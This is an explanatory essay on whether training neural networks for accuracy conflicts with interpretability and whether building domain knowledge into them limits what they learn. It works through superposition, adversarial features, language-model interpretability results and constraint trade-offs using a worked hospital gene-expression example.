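# Does building domain knowledge into a neural network limit it, and does training for performance work against explanation?

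## What does the argument claim?

Interpretability research studies how machine-learning models turn inputs into outputs, and how far people can follow the process. Most of these models are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions containing millions or billions of numbers that a computer, rather than a person, adjusts during training. According to one argument in the field, making a network perform well conflicts with making it easy to explain, because training for performance tends to produce internal workings that people cannot readily put into words. The obvious remedy is to design the network around what experts already know, but according to the argument, this limits what the network can learn. Researchers disagree about whether the conflict is real, partly because the argument combines two claims that need different evidence.

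### A network that predicts a disease

Suppose a hospital wants to predict from a tissue sample whether a patient has a certain disease. A laboratory measures the activity of each of 20,000 genes in the sample, which gives a list of 20,000 numbers, x. A neural network takes x and returns an estimate of the probability that the patient has the disease.

A neural network has layers of units, also called neurons, between its input and output. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The first layer computes h = σ(Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W a table of weights, b a list of offsets, σ the nonlinear function and h the list of outputs. The next layer receives only h, which is a representation of the patient. If the first layer has 500 units, it turns 20,000 measurements into 500 numbers, and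 nobody has decided in advance what any of the 500 should stand for.

Training sets the network's weights. The hospital supplies records of past patients with known diagnoses and a loss function that measures how far the network's predictions fall from those diagnoses. The performance objective is to lower this loss, so an algorithm changes the weights a little at a time in whatever direction lowers it. An ordinary loss function has no term for biology or readability, so two sets of weights that predict equally well get the same score even if a biologist could understand only one of them.

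A network's architecture is its number of layers and units and the connections between them, which the designers fix before training. Each setting of the weights θ gives one function f_θ, and the set of all functions an architecture can produce is its function class. Training can only pick a function from that set. If the designers cut every connection leading from one gene, the predictions can't depend on that gene, however much data is used in training. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, call the size of this set the model's expressivity. They count one model as more expressive than another if it can approximate at least every function that the other can.

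*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify a single picture. A printout of all of these would be a complete explanation but of no use to a human reader. Gilpin and colleagues therefore judge explanations on two scales: completeness, meaning how accurately they describe the system, and simplicity in terms that the user understands. They say it is difficult to score well on both at once.

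### Interpretability and explainability

Many authors use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, but Gambhir and colleagues distinguish them. They define interpretability in terms of a model's structure, as the extent to which a person can follow, at least roughly, the steps it takes from input to output. Explainability is the ability to map that understanding onto existing knowledge in the relevant scientific domain.

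Suppose someone inspects unit 12 in the hospital's network and finds that its value is close to the plain sum of the activity of forty genes, and that a higher value raises the predicted probability of disease. The unit is then interpretable, and finding this out takes no knowledge of biology. If a biologist recognises that the forty genes take part in inflammation, the unit also has an explanation. It remains interpretable but unexplained if the genes have no known connection. Physicists use many models that are interpretable but unexplained. Gambhir and colleagues give the example of the formulas for how the density of dark matter falls with distance from the centre of a halo. Cosmologists understand how each parameter shapes the curve but cannot explain why the curve has that form. On these definitions, people cannot explain a model without interpreting it at least in part, because someone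 has to identify a feature of the model before connecting it to anything.

Explainability therefore depends on the state of the field as well as on the model. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) raises the question of what an explanation should look like in a domain with little theory, such as predicting the ratings of new films.

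Other sources use the two words differently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) nearly swaps them. In its *AI RMF 1.0*, a guide to managing the risks of AI, explainability concerns the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability concerns what its output means given its purpose. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, the philosophers Doboszewski and Elder (2026) reserve "interpretable" for models that are transparent from the beginning and "explainable" for opaque models to which someone adds an explanation afterwards. The distinction between structure and domain content suits this argument best, because the argument is about what happens when people put domain content into the structure.

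The argument also uses a contrast that Doboszewski and Elder draw under different names, between models that are interpretable by design and post-hoc explanations. A model is interpretable by design if its makers restrict it before training so that people can read its workings directly. The standard example is a short decision tree, which checks whether one gene is above a certain level, uses the answer to choose the next check, and continues until it reaches a diagnosis. A post-hoc explanation leaves the network as it is and applies a separate method after training. One such method, LIME, takes a single patient, slightly alters the measurements many times, records how the network's prediction changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula describes the network's behaviour only near that patient. Critics object that such an explanation shows one way the network might work,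 which may not be how it does work.

Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, point out that people apply the label "interpretable by design" both to models whose form obeys the constraints of a domain and to models that are transparent to an observer. A model can have either property without the other. A formula with five terms is transparent, but nobody can say what it means if each term is an elaborate machine-made feature. The designers of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, built in the fact that parts of a protein lying close together in space have correlated mutation histories, but Gambhir and colleagues still class the model as extremely difficult to interpret.

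### Two claims

Claim A is that the representations that help performance often differ from those that would help explanation. Claim B is that building domain constraints into a network restricts the model's form and works only where knowledge or data is abundant.

To test claim A, researchers examine unconstrained networks to see whether their parts correspond to anything people recognise. To test claim B, they train a constrained and an unconstrained network on the same data and compare how well they predict. Either claim could be true while the other is false. Suppose the hospital's unconstrained network mixes every biological process across all its units, so that no single unit has a recognisable meaning, but a network wired along known gene pathways predicts just as well, even with an incomplete pathway map and only a few hundred patients. Claim A would then be true and claim B false,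 and the hospital could have a readable model without losing accuracy. If instead the unconstrained network had separate units for inflammation and cell division, and the wired network did worse because the map left out important genes, claim A would be false and claim B true. It would then make sense to train the network without constraints and interpret it afterwards.

Particle physics has a real case somewhat similar to that last one. *Deep Learning and its Application to LHC Physics* (Guest, Cranmer and Whiteson, 2018) describes an experiment by Baldi and colleagues on separating the decay of hypothetical new Higgs bosons from background collisions. Some networks received basic measurements, the energy and momentum of each object in the collision. Others received quantities that physicists calculate from those measurements, such as the invariant mass, which indicates what particle the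 observed ones came from. Deep networks given only the basic measurements significantly outperformed shallow networks that relied on the physicists' quantities, so those quantities had left out useful information. Yet the collisions that the deep network selected showed that it had learned to recognize the invariant mass without being given it.

This evidence suggests that both claims are true but doesn't prove either. The evidence about invariant mass comes from which collisions the network selected, and a network can behave as if it tracked a quantity without storing it anywhere a person could find. The networks also differed in both depth and inputs. When Baldi and colleagues repeated the exercise on a search for supersymmetric particles, the advantage almost disappeared, and a shallow network using the basic measurements did nearly as well as the others.

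Claim B also has two parts, and the first is much easier to establish. A built-in constraint restricts the model almost by definition, because it removes functions from the function class. The harder question is whether any of those functions were worth having. If the true relation between genes and disease is still in the set, the restriction doesn't reduce accuracy, and it leaves fewer wrong functions that training could arrive at. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, a 2025 review, describes a similar case in PELICAN, a particle-physics network that respects the symmetry of special relativity and ignores the order in which the particles are listed. The design made the network less complex, and both interpretability and performance improved. So a constraint need not reduce performance. But the symmetry of special relativity is extremely well established, and the result doesn't show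 what happens when the built-in knowledge is as incomplete as a map of gene pathways.

### Where knowledge enters a model

Designers can put domain knowledge into a network's input, loss function or architecture, according to *A review of some techniques for inclusion of domain-knowledge* (Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues, 2022). Claim B does not apply equally to all three.

The hospital might add an input column giving the average activity of all known inflammation genes. Chemists similarly give a network a feature that equals 1 if a molecule has three fused benzene rings and 0 otherwise. If the raw measurements stay in, the network can ignore the addition. If the expert's columns replace the raw measurements, the model takes the form g(φ(x)), where x is the raw measurements, φ is the expert's summary and g is whatever the network learns. Two patients with the same summary must then get the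 same prediction, however much they differ otherwise. The physicists' quantities lost information in this way in the Higgs experiment. Guest, Cranmer and Whiteson also describe a separate study of identifying the particles behind a jet (a spray of debris from a collision), in which supplying raw and expert quantities together gave the best performance.

Knowledge can be added to the loss function as a penalty. The total loss becomes L_prediction + λ·L_knowledge, where λ sets how heavily a violation counts. The hospital could penalise any network whose predicted risk falls as the activity of a known risk gene rises. Training may still settle on a network that breaks the rule if breaking it lowers the prediction loss by more than the penalty adds.

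The architecture allows no such exceptions. If the designers connect each gene only to units standing for the pathways it belongs to, the model can never learn a link that the pathway map lacks. This is a built-in constraint in the strict sense, and claim B bears on it most directly. Such constraints are also laborious to build. *Sample-Efficient Behavior Cloning Using General Domain Knowledge* (2025) notes that specialised architectures require both domain knowledge and engineering skill, and that each serves only a certain family of tasks.

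There is decent evidence across all these routes that domain knowledge can improve prediction. Dash and colleagues reproduce results over some 70 datasets in which two kinds of network became more accurate when given domain knowledge. However, *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (2022), which draws on a comparison over 73 datasets, warns that simply providing domain knowledge does not guarantee that anyone will find the model intelligible.

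### Two meanings of abundant data

The phrase "only where data is abundant" hides an ambiguity that changes what claim B predicts.

Enough data can mean enough labels to train the constrained parts. If a hospital wants a middle layer whose units represent inflammation and tissue damage, it needs patients with measurements of both, as well as a diagnosis. Networks that write a sentence justifying each decision also need additional data. Gilpin and colleagues note that developers train these networks on large sets of explanations written by people. More data of this kind makes the constraint workable.

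It can also mean enough ordinary examples, gene measurements paired with diagnoses, for an unconstrained network to learn the structure by itself. More data of this sort makes the constraint unnecessary. Built-in knowledge should then help most when examples are few, as *Improving Deep Learning Models via Constraint-Based Domain Knowledge* (2020) argues. The jet studies support this too. Networks whose structure followed the way a jet's particles group together had fewer parameters, and Guest, Cranmer and Whiteson report that they needed far less training data.

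A hospital with 300 patients therefore gets opposite advice depending on the constraint. Wiring the network by pathway requires a map but no extra labels, so a shortage of patients is a reason to try it. A layer of named medical quantities requires labels that the hospital may not have. Claim B is plausible for constraints that need their own labels, but for the rest it seems to get the effect of data backwards. It is less clear whether built-in knowledge still helps once ordinary examples are plentiful. *A Roadmap to Domain Knowledge Integration in Machine Learning* (2022) calls it an open question whether to build knowledge in or scale up a simple model, though it favors using knowledge at any scale.

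### The main positions

In particle physics, Guest, Cranmer and Whiteson write that "generically we should anticipate a trade-off between performance and interpretability", because a neural network working on many inputs at once does not give physicists simple formulas they can inspect. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that there is a general trade-off and holds that, with additional work, people can usually build an interpretable model of comparable accuracy. Doboszewski and Elder compare the two views and observe that this work requires significant subject expertise, so the trade-off may be between interpretability and effort.

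Other papers say the answer depends on the case. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) holds that the trade-off need not arise for tabular data, meaning rows and columns of named quantities, in contrast to images and natural language. The effort can include computing time as well as the expert's work. In the comparisons that *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) reports, a method that finds especially compact decision trees took up to a hundred times as long to run as the ordinary method. The hospital's data are also tabular, but they have 20,000 columns, and *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) finds that traditional interpretable models are typically less accurate when the relationships are high-dimensional or strongly nonlinear.

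## Why would a network trained for accuracy form representations people cannot read?

The loss doesn't measure readability, so claim A needs some other reason why a network trained for accuracy would become hard to read. Researchers have proposed several. The weaker ones show only that training favors neither readable nor unreadable representations, while the stronger ones show that an unreadable network can reach a lower loss.

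### Rotated representations

Suppose the hospital's network has a hidden layer with two units and no nonlinear function. By luck, unit 1 holds the patient's level of inflammation and unit 2 holds the rate of cell division. For one patient, the hidden layer's values are h = (2, 1). The next layer has weights W = (3, 1), so it computes a risk score of 3×2 + 1×1 = 7. A biologist can read this network and see that inflammation counts three times as much as cell division.

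A rotation R turns every pair (a, b) into (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b), so the patient's hidden values become Rh = (0.4, 2.2). If we also replace the next weights W with WRᵀ, where Rᵀ is the transpose of R and undoes the rotation, the new weights are (1, 3) and the score is again 1×0.4 + 3×2.2 = 7. The score stays the same for every patient because RᵀR leaves any pair of numbers unchanged, so WRᵀRh = Wh. Multiplying the previous layer's weights by R is enough to produce the rotated values.

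The two networks have the same architecture and loss, but unit 1 now holds 0.6 times inflammation minus 0.8 times cell division, a quantity with no name in biology. Of the infinitely many rotations, only quarter turns keep one process in each unit, so a network that starts from random weights would end up with a readable version only by luck. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes the same argument about word embeddings, the lists of numbers with which language models represent words. More generally, many different models can fit the same data equally well.

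The rotation moves the information around without destroying it. A biologist could average the hidden values of patients with severe inflammation, subtract the average for otherwise similar patients without it, and recover the direction in which inflammation varies. Researchers can find a "gender direction" in word embeddings similarly, by subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "woman". So the rotation argument is a reason not to expect meaning in single units, but it doesn't show that the layer as a whole is unreadable.

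Nonlinear functions weaken the argument further. A common one, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. If a patient has values (1, 2) and a ReLU is applied to each unit, nothing changes in the original network, and the score is 3×1 + 1×2 = 5. In the rotated network the values are (−1, 2), the ReLU turns them into (0, 2), and the score is 1×0 + 3×2 = 6. The networks no longer compute the same thing, so training can lead to one rather than the other. Elhage and colleagues say such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that something in the architecture makes the individual units special and may encourage features to line up with them. They cite an image classifier, InceptionV1, in which many early units clearly respond to curves and similar shapes.

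In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, some units have a nonlinearity, but the residual stream, a list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the architecture favors lining up features with individual numbers. Yet even units with a nonlinearity often respond to several unrelated things. A rotated basis can't explain this, because the architecture does give these units some reason to line up with single features.

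### More features than units

Superposition might explain why a network trained for accuracy forms representations people cannot read. Elhage and colleagues use "feature" roughly for a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably devote a unit. They assume that a network represents each feature by a direction, so that a layer's activity is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. A layer with n units can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of possible directions grows exponentially with n if they need only be almost at right angles. Features then interfere with one another, because one active feature looks like slight activity in others. This interference does little harm if features seldom occur together.

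A small example shows how sharing dimensions can lower the loss. Elhage and colleagues study three features in two dimensions but leave out the solution in which all three share the space evenly, so the arithmetic here is not theirs. Suppose three biological processes are each active (value 1) in a patient with probability p, independently of one another, and otherwise inactive (value 0). The network must store them in two numbers and recover all three. It gives each process a direction of length 1, at 120 degrees to the other two. To recover a process, it measures how far the stored point lies along that process's direction and applies a ReLU with no offset. Because the directions are 120 degrees apart, an active process contributes 1 to its own measurement and −0.5 to each of the others.

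| Active processes | Probability | Readings | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (1−p)³ | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| One | 3p(1−p)² | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Two | 3p²(1−p) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Three | p³ | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

The expected squared error of the shared design is 1.5p²(1−p) + 3p³, or 1.5p²(1+p). The readable alternative gives two processes a unit each and drops the third. Its squared error is 1 whenever the third process is active, so its expected error is p. If each process is active in a tenth of patients, the expected error is 0.0165 with sharing and 0.1 with the readable design. Sharing has the lower error until p reaches about 0.46. If the readable design can output the average for the missing process instead of zero, its expected error falls to p(1−p), and sharing has the lower error only until p reaches one third.

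The ReLU makes this possible. Without it, the readings of −0.5 would count as errors even when only one process was active, and the expected error of sharing would be 1.5p(1+p), which is always greater than p.

The better-performing design is hard to read unit by unit. If the first process points along the axis of unit 1, that unit goes up when the first process is active and down when the second or third is. Unit 2 goes up for the second process and down for the third. A patient with stored values (0, 0) may have none of the processes or all three.

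Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this kind to see whether they would learn such solutions. They generated artificial data in which each feature was zero with probability S and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed the features x into h = Wx and reconstructed them as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The loss was Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity (S = 0), the network stored the two most important features in a dimension each and did not store the rest. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

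They also looked for the boundary between these solutions in the case of two features and one dimension. As they varied the sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature, the best solution switched abruptly between ignoring a feature, giving it the dimension to itself and storing the two in opposite directions. The readability of these networks therefore depends heavily on the data, because features get their own dimensions when they are few and common but share them when they are numerous and rare.

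This is a stronger argument for claim A than rotation, because the unreadable solution has a strictly lower loss. But it rests on very small networks and invented data. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks, and that some of the geometry looks "too elegant to be true". The amount of superposition also isn't fixed. In toy networks with 1,000 features, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that frequent features tend to be better represented, and that weight decay, a training setting that controls the size of the weights, works well for changing the degree of superposition. Other researchers train language models with most of their weights held at zero, hoping to get parts with clearer meanings.

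If Elhage and colleagues are right about superposition, a real network approximates a much larger one in which each feature has its own unit. A method that recovered those features would make the network readable, provided people could recognise the features once they were separated.

### Patterns that people do not perceive

Research on adversarial examples casts doubt on that assumption. An adversarial example is an input, usually a photograph, changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network misclassify it. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used a simple mathematical example to show how training for accuracy might cause this weakness.

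In the hospital version of their case, one measurement agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of patients. Another 10,000 measurements each average 0.03 above a baseline in sick patients and 0.03 below it in healthy ones, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Any one of these gives the right diagnosis only about 51% of the time, but averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise and gives the right diagnosis in more than 99% of patients. A network trained only for accuracy will therefore rely on the 10,000 weak measurements, even though a doctor would find the single strong one much easier to think about.

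An adversary who may shift each measurement by 2η (0.06 here) can reverse the average, and the classifier then gets fewer than 1% of patients right. Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier in this setting faces a limit. If p is the reliability of the single strong measurement, any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has an accuracy under attack of at most δ·p/(1−p). With p at 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary patients can be at most 19% accurate under attack. More data doesn't help, because the conflict lies in the data distribution itself.

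The theorem concerns a distribution designed to have no classifier that is both robust and highly accurate, so it can't show that real data are like this. The experiments suggest that real data are at least somewhat similar. They used adversarial training, in which the network learns from the small alterations of each example that most increase its error. With few training examples, this improved ordinary accuracy, particularly on images of handwritten digits. With more examples, it led to lower accuracy than ordinary training. But the pixels that most affected the adversarially trained networks' predictions matched what people see in the picture much more closely.

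In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested whether ordinary photographs contain useful patterns that people can't see. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. With classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an adversary makes the worst permitted change to each input. A useful, non-robust feature has an average above zero on ordinary inputs but not after the adversary's changes.

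In one experiment, the researchers took photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, and chose a new class for each one. They altered each photograph very slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to the new class, and then labelled it with that class. A picture that still looked exactly like a dog might be labelled "cat". In one version, they chose the new classes at random, so people could infer almost nothing about a picture's label by looking at it. A fresh network trained on these pictures classified the original, unaltered test photographs with good accuracy. The imperceptible alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of the new classes.

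In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed such patterns from the training images. For each photograph, they adjusted the pixels of an unrelated picture until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded as it did to the photograph. The resulting training set contained mostly features that this network used. A new network trained on the set in the ordinary way had good accuracy both on normal photographs and under attack. When they repeated the procedure using an ordinary network instead of the adversarially trained one, the new network had good accuracy on normal photographs but almost no robustness to attack.

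They concluded from these results that an explanation method that favours patterns that make sense to people will hide features the network depends on, so people can't get explanations that are both meaningful and faithful without changing how they train the network. This conclusion is close to claim A.

Later work has complicated this account. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are entangled with things people do recognise, and respond to small but highly predictive parts of them, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, explaining these features in human terms may be easier than it first appeared. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, arguing that if they were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial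 Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial examples don't use non-robust features and instead exploit weaknesses in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for that possibility, and it doesn't contradict the experiment with the mislabelled photographs, which shows only that some imperceptible patterns are useful.

How useful these representations are also depends on where the network will be used. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that high accuracy on a fixed distribution often relies on shortcuts specific to one environment, and that methods which discourage shortcuts often lower accuracy on that distribution. Suppose one laboratory handles most of the hospital's severe cases and its equipment leaves a faint trace in the measurements. The trace improves predictions until the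 hospital changes laboratories. If training rewarded accuracy across many hospitals, the network would be less likely to rely on the trace, and might be both more accurate and easier to explain.

A pattern that people cannot perceive may still be readable. An average of 10,000 measurements is a very simple formula, so it is interpretable as Gambhir and colleagues use the word, but it lacks an explanation in terms of the domain. This evidence therefore bears more on explainability than on interpretability.

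### Short explanations of large models

Even if people could recognise every feature, a large network might contain too many for anyone to take in. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, starts from the finding that too much information overwhelms the people who receive an explanation, which limits how long a useful explanation can be. As models grow, an explanation of the same length must compress more. If an explanation consists of ten numbers, each number stands for 5 million parameters in a network of 50 million, and for 50 billion in a network of 500 billion. Sarkar grants that pictures can convey more than text with less effort, but for any given form of explanation, the compression still increases with the size of the model.

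The conclusion follows if the number of parameters measures how much there is to explain, which is doubtful. Sarkar cites the lottery ticket hypothesis, that a large network probably contains a much smaller one that could do equally well if trained alone. Sarkar also observes that physicists can describe much of how fluids behave while ignoring the particles. A short account of a large system can be good if it describes the system at the right level.

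Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a reason to expect that level to exist. They point out that a network can predict new cases only if it has picked up some regularity in its training data, and that anything regular is compressible. For example, an equation and a starting point can replace a long table of an ideal pendulum's positions over time. So a network that generalises well should have some description much shorter than its list of weights. But a short description can still be unreadable, as a zip file is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also assume that people can understand the algorithms such networks learn. They call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and without it their kind of interpretability research would be intractable.

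### Readable structure in networks trained for performance

Some networks partly support this optimism. The curve-detecting units in InceptionV1 are one example, and the particle-physics network that learned to recognise the invariant mass may be another. The most detailed evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of several of its Claude models.

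A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find the parts of a model's internal activity that the model could put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activity at one layer would change the final layer, both at the current token and at later ones. The Jacobian is a table of slopes that gives this effect for a single text. They average the table over a thousand texts to remove effects specific to any one text. They then combine the averaged table with the model's own conversion from final-layer activity to tokens, which gives every token in the vocabulary a direction inside the layer. Researchers can then list the tokens whose directions are most active at any point.

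This list consists of words because the method can produce nothing else. To test whether the model calculates with these directions, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. They then swapped the activity along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

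Swapping the middle concept, "spider", took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, "8", by about 17% of the network's depth. The model therefore seems to have used "spider" before it computed the number of legs, which makes it less likely that the concept swap worked because the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer.

They also tested whether the readable directions matter more than the rest of the activity. For 90 questions, they used a separate method to find the model's overall representation of the middle concept, then split it into a readable part, made of lens directions, and a remainder. The readable part usually accounted for only 10–15% of the variation in that representation. Swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. When they prevented the remainder from influencing the readable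 part, swapping the remainder worked in 6% of trials.

These results count against a strong version of claim A, because much of the network's computation here relies on the readable part of a representation. The structure also doesn't depend on the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, since Gurnee and colleagues found it in a base model, which had learned only to predict text.

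But much of what the model does doesn't use this structure. At any moment only about 25 lens directions are meaningfully active, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the layer's activity. In one test, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" along the lens directions. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. When the researchers suppressed the ten most active lens directions at each token across many layers, accuracy fell to almost zero on questions that required an unstated intermediate step, but the model could still judge the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

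The lens can only identify concepts that a single token can name, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they are related. In roughly the first third of the layers, its output is mostly unintelligible, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the method fails there or those layers contain nothing the model could put into words. Even in the middle layers, some lists make no sense to a reader.

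More of the model may be readable than the tenth that the lens can name, though. When researchers used another method to split the activity into features, those outside the lens directions mostly involved syntax and bookkeeping, which can sometimes be identified by other means.

Most of these experiments come from a company studying its own models, but outsiders have had some chance to examine the work. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that their questions helped change the study by Gurnee and colleagues during the spring. The two neuroscientists helped develop the theory of consciousness from which the study takes the term "global workspace", though Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which is a useful check on the method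 but falls far short of replicating the main results.

A language model may also be an unusually favourable case. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that its readable directions correspond to words because words are its only output. Every calculation must lead to a token, so later layers can more easily use a format close to the vocabulary. If so, training for performance itself favours some readable representations in language models. The hospital's network, however, outputs only a probability, and nothing in its training connects its hidden layer to the words that biologists use.

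Claim A should therefore be that representations which help performance "often" differ from those that would help explanation. A single readable representation that helps performance would refute "always", and "spider" seems to be one. Even with "often", the claim gives the hospital a reason to consider built-in constraints, particularly if its data contain many rare features or faint signals spread over thousands of genes. But it may not need them, since training without constraints may leave enough readable structure for its purposes. The hospital can't tell from the loss alone, so it would have to train the network and examine its representations.

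## How does a built-in constraint limit what a network can learn?

The hospital can restrict the network before training instead of training an unrestricted one and hoping that people can interpret its representations. Whether this reduces accuracy depends on which functions the restriction rules out and how many patients the hospital has.

### Masked connections

The simplest built-in constraint is a mask. The first layer of the hospital's network computes h = σ(Wx + b). To mask it, the designers write a table M of the same shape as W, with a 1 for each connection they allow and a 0 for each one they forbid. The layer then computes h = σ((M ∘ W)x + b), where ∘ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. A weight multiplied by 0 can't affect the output, so changing it can't lower the loss, and training never restores the connection.

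A mask can make a network much smaller. With 20,000 genes and 500 units, W has 10 million weights, but if M connects each unit to only 40 genes, 20,000 weights remain. In *The rise of scientific machine learning*, Noordijk, Garcia Gomez and colleagues (2024) review networks whose connections follow known biological interactions. They report that these networks overfit less than fully connected ones, meaning that they learn fewer chance patterns in the training data.

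Masks can also remove functions that the designers never meant to remove. Suppose gene A connects only to unit 1 and gene B only to unit 2. If the output is a weighted sum of the units, the network can't learn an interaction between A and B, because the output is a function of A plus a function of B. The network can still learn the interaction if a later layer feeds both units into another nonlinear function.

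KBANN, a system from 1990, is an early example of this kind of limit. It took its network's structure from if-then rules written by experts. *Incorporating Domain Knowledge into Deep Neural Networks* (Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues, 2021) reports that KBANN succeeded in many real applications but could only refine the rules it started with, not discover new ones. Some later systems added hidden units during training so that they could form new rules.

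### Additive models

Designers sometimes choose an additive model on purpose. It has the form f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + …, with one function for each measurement. If the measurements are gene levels, a doctor can plot each g as a curve and see how much that gene adds to the risk. But the model can't represent interactions, where the effect of one gene depends on the level of another.

The smallest example is "exclusive or", or XOR. Suppose a patient has the disease (value 1) when exactly one of two genes is active, and is healthy (value 0) when both or neither are. Suppose also that the four combinations are equally common. For any additive model,

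f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0),

because both sides equal g₁(0) + g₁(1) + g₂(0) + g₂(1). The true values add up to 0 on the left and 2 on the right, so the errors at the four points have to make up a difference of 2. Squared error punishes large errors disproportionately, so the best solution spreads the difference evenly, with an error of 0.5 at each point. The best additive model therefore predicts 0.5 for every patient, and its mean squared error is 0.25. Data from a million more patients would not improve it.

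Even with a threshold that turns the sum into a yes-or-no answer, the model can get at most three of the four combinations right. Adding one product term solves the problem, since A + B − 2AB gives the correct value for all four.

An additive model with a threshold can produce 14 of the 16 ways to assign a yes or no to the four combinations, all except XOR and its reverse. The restriction is therefore mild if measured by the number of functions it excludes, and it does no harm if the disease follows one of the 14.

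### Approximation, estimation and optimisation error

To see when a constraint pays off, it helps to split a network's error into parts. Let R(f) be the average error of a function f on new patients. Call the best function in the function class f*, the one that fits the training data best f̂, and the one that the training algorithm actually finds f̃. Then

R(f̃) = R(f*) + [R(f̂) − R(f*)] + [R(f̃) − R(f̂)].

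The first term is the approximation error, which more data can't reduce. The additive model's 0.25 is an example. If chance partly determines who gets the disease, this term also includes the error that no model could avoid. The first bracket is the estimation error, which arises because the function that best fits a few patients may fit them by coincidence. The second bracket is the optimisation error, which arises when the algorithm fails to find the best fit.

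A constraint can't lower the approximation error, because the best function in a subset can't be better than the best function in the full set. It tends to lower the estimation error, because a smaller set contains fewer functions that fit the training data by coincidence. It can raise or lower the optimisation error.

### The point at which a constraint stops helping

Suppose, as an invented example, that with n patients the constrained network has an error of 0.02 + 10/n and the free network has an error of 1000/n. The 0.02 is approximation error, caused by a gene map that leaves something out. The 10/n and 1000/n are estimation errors. In linear regression with a noise variance of 1, the estimation error is roughly the number of adjustable weights divided by the number of examples, so it is as if the constrained network had 10 weights and the free one 1,000. The example assumes that the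 algorithm always finds the best fit.

The two errors are equal when 0.02 = 990/n, which gives n = 49,500.

| Patients | Constrained, incomplete map | Constrained, complete map | Free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 0.022 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.021 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 49,500 | 0.0202 | 0.0002 | 0.0202 |
| 200,000 | 0.02005 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02001 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |

With fewer than 49,500 patients, the constraint helps even though the map is incomplete. With more, it limits performance, because the constrained network's error can't fall below 0.02 however many patients are added.

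If the map is complete, the 0.02 disappears and the constrained network's error is 10/n. That is below the unconstrained network's 1000/n for every n, so the constraint no longer imposes a ceiling. It still helps most when data are scarce, lowering the error by 0.198 with 5,000 patients and by only 0.00099 with a million.

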